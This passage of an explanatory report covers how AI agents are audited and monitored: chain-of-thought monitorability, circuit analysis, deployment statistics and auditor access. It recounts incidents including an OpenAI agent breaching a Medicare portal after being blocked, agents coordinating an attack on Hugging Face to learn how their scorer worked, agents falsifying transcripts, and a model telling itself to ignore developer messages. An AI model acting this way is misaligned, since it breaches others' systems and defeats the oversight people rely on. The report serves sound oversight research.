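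This makes monitorability worth preserving, and the newest measurements suggest that it is falling. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In the tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done. Depending on the test, Sol had to determine whether a hint had influenced the answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether Astra's output had some property, such as containing code that cheats its own tests.

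The score multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything detects every real case but scores 0, because it clears none of the others.

On average, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap mostly closes when Astra writes more. It did not close in two tests, where the testers' change shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought contained an "independent-looking rationale" for them. In one of these tests, which used health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's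 did. A lender that could keep only the chain of thought or only the final answer would therefore have no general rule for choosing between them.

OpenAI tested its own product and used one of its older models as the monitor, so the exact scores warrant caution. The finding that its new flagship is harder to monitor is more credible, because a company has little to gain by announcing this.

One likely reason for the decline is that models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without it than its predecessors could. A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which proposes that developers regularly publish indicators of monitorability, makes this the first of five conditions for monitoring to work. This matters for lending in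 particular because picking a few figures out of a loan file is an easy task by these standards. The model may not need the text to do it, in which case the text need not match what produced the figures. This is consistent with a result that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites from a test called MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when it also shaped the intermediate reasoning.

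Changes in how developers build models could leave less of the models' reasoning in text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before it writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until the reasoning no longer appeared as text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

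### Changing the numbers inside a model

One alternative is to examine the model's computation directly. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains components such as attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's.

To test whether a component matters, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. The lender's engineers could do this in four steps, if they had the model's weights:

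1. They run the model on the woman's file with the debt and save every activation.
2. They run it on the same file without the debt and save those activations too.
3. They run the first file again, but replace one attention head's activations with those from the second run.
4. If the model now leaves the debt out of its figures, that head carried information on which the answer depended.

This works like changing one step of a trajectory and rerunning the rest, but within a single model call. Ablation, a cruder version, replaces the component's activations with zeros or an average to see how the model does without it.

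Researchers combine many such tests to find a circuit, a small set of components that still produces the behaviour when the others are ablated (Sheng and Fu, 2026, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*). People often take that set to be the mechanism behind the behaviour.

An attribution graph is a similar map for one answer. Its points are features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have matched to recognisable ideas, such as "unpaid debt". Its arrows show estimates of how strongly each feature raised or lowered other features and the final output. A graph for the woman's file might show an arrow from "unpaid debt" to the figures and none from "punctual repayment". Researchers usually draw the graph from a simplified copy of the model, so an arrow is a hypothesis until someone changes the feature in the real model and gets the predicted effect.

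### When two analysts find different circuits

Evidence about a model's internal workings looks more solid than a chain of thought because it comes from experiments on the model itself. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion.

The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Analysts looking for the circuit behind this behaviour must choose, among other things, how to ablate a component, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options for seven such choices, using only options that appear in published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into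 a short statement of the sort a company might file with a regulator, such as "mainly early layers, spread over many components".

The flip rate F is the probability that two of these analyses, picked at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum is taken over all the statements. If six analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs of analysts disagree, so F is 53 per cent.

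Mahale measured 73.2 per cent, out of a maximum of 88.9 per cent for the nine statements that came up. The most common statement, found in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The second most common, found in 28.5 per cent, placed it in the late layers.

Mahale tested whether the circuits were only different descriptions of one mechanism by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of the examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. The circuits therefore behaved differently as well as looking different.

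The 73.2 per cent figure overstates the problem because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and it isn't surprising that very small and very large circuits lead to different statements. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. The rate for random circuits was 38.2 per cent, so the real ones do carry information. The calculation also gives every option equal weight, whereas practising analysts may favour a few. The choice of scoring method had the most influence, but even if all analysts used the same one, the overall rate would still be 59.4 per cent.

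More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and this happened more often with some scoring methods than with others. The study also covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

Other research has found more stability. Sheng and Fu summarise work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that the general algorithm and the types of component behind a behaviour can persist as a model trains and across models of different sizes, even when the individual attention heads change. Prakash and colleagues found that circuits for tracking who has what survived further training. These findings are compatible with Mahale's, because they concern different models or stages of training, whereas Mahale varied the analyst's choices for one fixed model.

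In Sheng and Fu's own experiments, on models trained to choose the next step of a logical proof, the measured overlap between two models' circuits depended heavily on the level of detail. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes close to what chance would produce. Overlap was much higher among the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but it dropped sharply once Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

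One of their results was more robust. In one group of models, they ablated components that belonged to the circuit for multi-rule proofs but not to the circuits for the single rules. The models got worse at multi-rule proofs but stayed about as good at the single rules. A direct test can therefore support a claim that certain parts matter for one task and not another, even if nobody can produce a unique map of the mechanism.

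### What each is worth in an appeal

If the woman appeals and asks whether the old debt decided the outcome, the best evidence is reruns of her case with and without the debt, which require neither a chain of thought nor a circuit. The dispute is harder to settle if she suspects that something else, such as her sex, affected the outcome.

In that dispute, the chain of thought helps her more than it helps the lender. If the text from her original run includes "she may soon take maternity leave", it proves that the model wrote this about her, and a panel could reasonably require the lender to show that the remark made no difference. If the text never mentions her sex, that is only weak evidence that her sex played no part, because models in the hint experiments often left out what had influenced them. The panel should also insist on the text from the original run, because if the lender asks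 the model months later why it chose those figures, the model will generate a new explanation that may have no connection with the original computation.

A damaging sentence in the model's stated reasoning still needs testing, because a model can mention something that had no effect on its answer. The sentence does suggest what to test, so the lender could rerun the file with "Mrs" changed to "Mr" and the reference to a maternity benefit removed. If the figures change consistently, the panel has evidence that these details affected them.

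A circuit would be of little use to the panel at present. The lender's expert could attribute the choice of figures to the late layers, while the woman's expert could make other defensible choices in the analysis and attribute it to the early ones. Neither answer would tell her what to correct. Mahale proposes that an analyst list every defensible combination of such choices and treat a claim as fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of them give the same statement, or more under a stricter standard. None of the statements in the study passed. The closest, at 72.9 per cent, was the simplest one for the affected person, which identified the part of the input that mattered most.

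Agreement between analysts would not be enough either. Mahale notes in the paper on agents that evidence can be perfectly stable and still track the wrong thing. For example, everyone who opens the record of a chain of thought reads the same words, whether or not they are true.

Both sources are good places for the engineers to start. If the chain of thought repeatedly mentions debts without their dates, the model may not be using the dates. A feature that responds equally to paid and unpaid debts would suggest the same, though engineers who rent their model over the internet usually can't see its activations. Either way, they can test the idea in an afternoon by giving the model fifty files with the debt marked as paid and fifty with it marked as outstanding, then comparing the figures it picks out.

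## What monitoring after deployment can measure

A test on a hundred files would show the engineers how the model treats a paid debt. But the lender has to measure what its agent does across thousands of real applications to find out how many applicants the fault affects and whether it became more common after the last update.

### Single cases and populations

Tracing the woman's refusal can prove that the fault exists, but a single case gives almost no information about how common it is.

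Population figures can reveal faults that no single case would show. Suppose the agent refuses 22 per cent of applicants from one district and 18 per cent from another where incomes and debts are similar. Every refusal might have a complete trace and a plausible reason, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might uphold them all. But with 5,000 applicants from each district, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 4 points needs an explanation. The engineers couldn't find it from the figures alone and would have to rerun individual files with the postcode changed.

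Rare faults like the old debts are the opposite, since they show up in a trace but not in the totals.

### The six categories in NIST's study

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has surveyed what organisations try to measure once a system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six categories. It counts any measurement of a working system as monitoring, but leaves out broader trends such as how many firms adopt AI. This report adds the examples from lending.

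| Category | What it asks | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refusals that rest on false data |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | How often calls to the scoring tool fail |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | How often loan officers overrule the agent |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Applications that contain hidden instructions to the agent |
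| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | The share of refusal letters that give a specific reason |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups are losing access to credit |

The NIST team drafted its categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and a larger group of 157. These add up to 216, but the report also gives a total of over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

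This method is good for finding out what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected the subject.

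Participants complained most broadly about the lack of trusted methods. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and weak incentives to report incidents.

Some problems are specific to one category of monitoring. In operations, logs may be scattered across many systems. In security, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being watched. In compliance, participants said that many organisations don't check whether customers break their terms of service. The effects of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to follow because the developer can't see or recall every copy.

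### From an outcome to an alarm

Suppose the lender wants to know how often its agent wrongly refuses people. It would have to go through seven steps:

1. Choose an outcome. A wrongful refusal could mean one that rested on false data, or the refusal of someone who would have repaid. The lender chooses false data because it can check for that now.
2. Define the denominator, the total against which it sets the count. Ten wrongful refusals are 0.01 per cent of 100,000 applications and 0.05 per cent of 20,000 refusals. If all ten people appealed, they are 5 per cent of 200 appeals.
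3. Draw a sample. A random sample of all refusals includes people who never suspected a mistake, whereas a sample of appeals leaves them out.
4. Obtain the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case. Here, a reviewer fetches a fresh file and compares it with the one the agent read.
5. Compare the result with a baseline, such as the rate among refusals that loan officers made before the agent arrived.
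6. Set a threshold for taking action.
7. Assign someone to act, with the authority to stop the agent.

The workshop participants had trouble with the later steps. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The lender handles about 1,900 applications a week and normally refuses 20 per cent of them, so chance alone typically moves the weekly refusal rate by about 0.9 points. An alarm set at 21.8 per cent would go off by chance about once a year. One set at 22.7 per cent would go off by chance about once in 14 years, but if the true rate rose to 22 per cent, it would take about a month on average to go off. These figures assume that the mix of applicants stays the same,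 but it changes with the seasons, so false alarms would be more frequent.

### How many clean cases are enough

If reviewers check a sample and find no faults, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p and the cases are independent. The probability of finding no faults in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, statisticians look for the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

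(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean cases, the lender can exclude a fault rate above 1 per cent. By the same rule, excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or 1,000 hours of review at two minutes each. If the reviewers find one fault, they need about 47,000 cases with no second fault to exclude that rate.

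Independence matters because wrongful refusals can cluster. Suppose all ten of a year's wrongful refusals happened in one week, when the database failed to update. Reviewers could check 30,000 applications from other months without finding any of them, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the fault was rarer than 1 in 10,000. A random sample from the whole year would reduce this risk. Even then, the result applies only to the agent as it was that year, and it may not hold after the supplier replaces the language model.

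The lender would probably find rare faults, such as old debts, faster by checking only files that nobody has updated for a year. To estimate how common these faults are across all its files, though, it would also need to know how many files are that old and check some of the newer ones.

### Why most alerts can be false

An organisation can have software check every case instead of a sample. Suppose a developer runs a monitor on a million sessions with its AI system, 100 of which are harmful. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

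| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred identifies a harmful session, because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. This monitor would score 0.98 on the measure that OpenAI used for Astra's chain of thought. Yet a team that spent two minutes on each alert would need about 337 hours to find 99 harmful sessions.

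If a second check keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, the team is left with about 94 true alerts and 100 false ones. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both are language models that mistake crime fiction for real criminal plans, the second will pass on many of the first one's errors.

The monitor is even worse at measuring how common harm is. It flags about 1 per cent of sessions, roughly a hundred times the true rate. A statistician who knows its error rates can correct for this and recover the figure of 100 harmful sessions. But if the statistician assumes a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and it is actually 1.1 per cent, the correction gives about 1,120. To publish a reliable rate for such rare events, the developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

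### When the right answer never arrives

Checking a file for false data takes minutes. If the lender had instead defined a wrongful refusal as turning down someone who would have repaid, wrongful refusals would be much harder to measure. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and even approved borrowers may take years to repay or default. Rao and colleagues cite work by Dolin and colleagues, who found that correct answers after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable.

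The lender can calculate the agent's accuracy only for people the agent approved. If the agent refused every freelancer, the repayment records would include no freelancers, and the agent's accuracy could still look excellent.

The lender could estimate how many of the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a random sample of them. If it lent $5,000 each to 500 of the 20,000 people it would normally refuse, and 30 per cent repaid nothing, it would lose $750,000 and learn the group's repayment rate to within about 4 percentage points.

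The lender could use cheaper substitutes, but they measure something else. It could ask experienced loan officers to judge whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but this would measure how often the agent agrees with loan officers. It could also count payments missed in the first three months. This would give results sooner, but still only for approved borrowers, and it would miss those who start well and default later.

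### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. If a factory closes, a lender may get more applications from people without work. It can detect this by comparing applicants' incomes this month with last year's, without knowing who repaid their loans.

Sometimes the applications look the same, but what they indicate about repayment changes. If rents rise sharply, an income that used to cover the repayments may no longer do so. The lender would see this only in the repayments, and by then it may have made thousands of bad loans.

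One workshop participant asked how monitoring for drift changes when people respond quickly to what they find. If a manager adjusts the cut-off score every week to keep refusals at 20 per cent, the refusal rate will stay flat however much the applicants change, so the lender would also have to track the cut-off.

The system can also change while the applicants stay the same, for example when the supplier updates its model. The lender could check for this by running the agent every week on the same 500 old files. If the outcomes change more than they usually do between runs, the agent or its tools must have changed, because the files are identical.

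### Whether a metric measures what it names

Suppose the lender's monthly report lists an "error rate", defined as the share of refusals that the lender reverses on appeal. This rate falls when the agent makes fewer mistakes, but also when the lender makes the appeal form longer and people give up.

Participants at the NIST workshops named two general versions of this problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If managers earn a bonus for a low error rate, they may settle disputes informally before anyone registers an appeal. The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where data are easy to get. Appeals are already in a database, so people count them and miss the applicants who didn't appeal because they believed the refusal was correct.

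The lender can check the appeals figure against reviews of randomly chosen refusals. If reversals fall by half but reviewers still find false data in the same share of those refusals, the appeals figure no longer tracks errors. Customer surveys need a similar check, because one participant said that people tend to ignore automatic pop-ups unless they are unhappy.

### What developers and public bodies measure

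AI developers hold the largest records of how people use their products, and much of the content is private. Clio, a tool from Anthropic, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so analysts can study the groups without reading individual chats. OpenAI has also published aggregate findings about its users.

According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't establish what users intend or reveal the full effects on society, and that its findings may not carry over to other AI systems. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, if a tool hid every group of fewer than 1,000 conversations to protect the people in it, it would show roughly how many people ask for help with homework but miss a group of 100 harmful conversations in a million.

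A developer can look more closely at its own staff's work. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to review sessions with its internal coding agents and learn how often and in what ways they misbehave, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Many of the behaviours monitored tend to appear only in long sessions with real tools, which pre-release tests rarely reproduce.

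Field studies, in which researchers observe people using a system in their normal work, can measure what logs don't record. A log may show that a loan officer approved a refusal without showing whether she read the file. The lender could plant errors in 60 practice files and count how many its officers notice. If they notice 42, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 12 points, although officers who know about the study may read more carefully than usual. Practitioners repeatedly asked NIST for guidance on such studies. One complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects.

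Public bodies have mostly collected reports of incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, a separate collection, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically gathers and classifies news reports. A typical OECD entry, *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), describes how the consultancy partly refunded the Australian government for a report with citations that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made up. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

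Entries in incident databases are useful as a list of things that can go wrong. A firm that commissions reports could reasonably start checking citations after reading about the Deloitte case. But the entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports had no invented citations, or how many had some that went unnoticed. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause could be more failures, more use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. Each database also has its own criteria for what counts as an incident.

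Incident reports are also a poor way to find harm that is spread thinly across many people. If the agent refused one district's applicants slightly too often, it might affect thousands of people without any single case standing out enough for a reporter to cover.

Developers have begun to publish incidents themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had done things the company did not intend, and it set up a process for staff to report more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one case, a model wrote instructions to itself in 27 summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. To turn this count into a rate, a reader would need to know how many summaries OpenAI searched and how reliably its search found such instructions.

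OpenAI discovered that case on 9 August, and others on 9 July and 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The public therefore learned of these cases 38 to 114 days after OpenAI did.

### The Medicare portal

The delay can be even longer when measured from the event itself. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent without the safeguards of its public models and asked it to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The best record of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

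| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
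| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces the breach | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign of access to patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also created a small test file on the server.

Routine monitoring did not find the Medicare breach. OpenAI had recorded the run, but nobody had looked at the record. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then searched billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. The search identified the Medicare run, and OpenAI could then use its record to describe how the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

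Such a search is hard because of the number of runs involved. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one run in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alerts for every billion runs. OpenAI has since widened its review to about 50 petabytes of data and expects it to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the review uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day, so three months would cost at least US$45 million.

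A narrower monitor might have caught the breach as it happened. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which found a way around. Software could raise an alert whenever a website refuses an agent access and the agent keeps trying by other means. This would also flag many harmless runs, such as an agent retrying a broken link, but reviewers would have far fewer runs to check than if they searched everything.

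Discovery accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI took at least 29 more days to tell the Australian government, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email. Neither organisation had a quick way to reach its people who could act.

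Reporting early can mean reporting less accurately. In September, a minister said that the agent's dealings with the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appeared entirely normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data there before it turned to Medicare. Even so, a short warning in August would have let Services Australia look for the flaw a month sooner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

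OpenAI's new process for publishing incidents would not by itself have fixed this. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the process allows six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, but complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Australia plans to make such reports compulsory.

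One case can't show how long detection usually takes, and an average over all known cases would be too low because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The Medicare breach could easily have been one of those, since OpenAI accepted at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. Services Australia could examine its own server once it knew where to look, but it depended on the evidence that OpenAI offered to provide about the agent's other attempts and the task that led to them.

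## Who can inspect the records, and on whose terms

Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI because the company that runs an AI system usually holds nearly all the evidence of what it did. For the same reason, an outside auditor has to ask the company for access, and what it grants her determines which questions she can answer.

### Five kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three broad kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. For agents, it helps to divide this last category further, because an auditor can learn different things from records of past runs than from training data or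 conversations with staff.

| Access | What it could tell an auditor about the lender's agent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether an old debt lowers an invented applicant's chances | What happened in the woman's case |
| Logs and transcripts | What the agent read and did that morning | What it would have done with a different file |
| Model weights | How the model might behave on inputs that nobody has tried | Whether anyone has used such inputs |
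| Training data | Whether training rewarded quick refusals | Whether the lender knew |
| Staff | Who noticed the fault, and why nobody repaired it | Whether their memories are accurate |

Querying a model is easy and needs little cooperation from its developer, but it can miss behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Suppose one three-word phrase in an application made the model ignore every debt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion such phrases, and an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all. With access to the model's weights, she could calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the results to choose which phrases to try, though she might still miss the one that matters. Casper and colleagues add that she could train the model a little further to see whether an ability the developer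 had suppressed comes back.

However, a model's weights don't record its past decisions. Even with every weight in the lender's model, she could not determine whether the agent had refused the woman, so white-box access can't replace logs.

Some developers now give outsiders much more than query access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

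### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, a serious incident, tested this kind of access. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face together.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with:

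- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw chain of thought;
- a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files;
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed to analyse the rest.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for, and everything else was out of scope. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report.

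### What the investigators established

They could reconstruct most of the sequence. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up the main board on 8 July, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. About 1,200 agents used the board in all, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

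Those participation figures depended on the third visit. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody could have used that set to work out what share of the board's users became attackers, because OpenAI had selected it for attackers. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched the board and found 1,196 transcripts.

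OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, as The Decoder recounted in July. METR also concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

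Hugging Face could not have discovered this alone, because it counted about 17,600 automated actions but had no access to the agents' reasoning. The agents also wrote to each other on a board and acted on what they read there, so their messages are evidence of their plans even if some of the chains of thought are unfaithful.

### What they could not establish

The investigation did not show how training had led the agents to behave this way. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions, but this was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

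That model, an unreleased research system, accounted for about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so METR could not run it. This was a reasonable security precaution, but it meant METR could not test whether the model would still join the attack if given a solvable task in the same environment. The finding that impossible tasks contributed to the attack therefore rests on the sequence of events and the agents' stated reasons.

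Agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's review did not cover either of these, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI replaced a server on 6 July, which it said erased an earlier board. METR saw one transcript from before then, and otherwise had only OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

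### More text than anyone could read

To check how complete its data were, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that it had transcripts for slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, and all the falsifications it found were small.

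The larger problem was length, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 if each were only that long.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls "often-unreliable". They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second copy to review the case, and that copy suggested the first might have overstated how worrying the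 behaviour was.

Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Software can count the agents that used the board by searching for a fixed piece of text, and a person can check the search. The anecdotes about what agents thought and why depend much more on Sol's selection and summaries, and METR often could not verify these by reading the transcripts in depth.

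### Did the terms compromise the investigation?

Critics of such arrangements argue that an investigator who needs a company's permission cannot be fully independent of it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, said in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". The company can choose a different evaluator next time.

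METR gives this argument some support. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgment in drafting, editing and redacting. It also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments, including to the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others.

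The investigators reply that they stand by their conclusions and that the report discloses any omission important to those conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI invited them back twice, supplied more data when they asked and let its researchers talk to them during a busy period. No law required this, and METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent for voluntary access.

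The report is embarrassing enough to OpenAI that heavy editing seems unlikely. The scope probably mattered more than the redactions. Readers learned in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. METR could not have answered that question even with full editorial freedom, because it had agreed not to investigate it. The case is a mixed precedent, because another company could now offer six days and seven questions and say it had met the standard.

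### What finding the root cause would take

METR described a more ambitious kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder lists the access this would need, most of which went beyond what METR then received.

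| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

Searching the training data could show that agents had earned rewards for working together to cheat. This would suggest a cause but not prove it, because thousands of other things also happened during training. A stronger test is for the developer to train one model with the suspect data and another without it, then compare how often each misbehaves. Doing this with a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so the developer would probably use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of the training,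 and the result might not hold for the original model.

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing a narrower one first. On that view, the six days at OpenAI were a reasonable start, but the cause still has to be found.

### Flight recorders

After a plane crash, investigators can examine what they need without negotiating with the airline. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation whose sole purpose is to prevent accidents. Airlines must carry flight recorders. In the United States, the flight data recorder on a newer airliner records 88 kinds of measurement, such as speed and the position of the controls, and keeps at least 25 hours of data. A separate device records sound in the cockpit. Recorders cost little compared with an aircraft, but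 finding them can be expensive. The search for those from Air France flight 447 took almost two years and cost tens of millions of euros.

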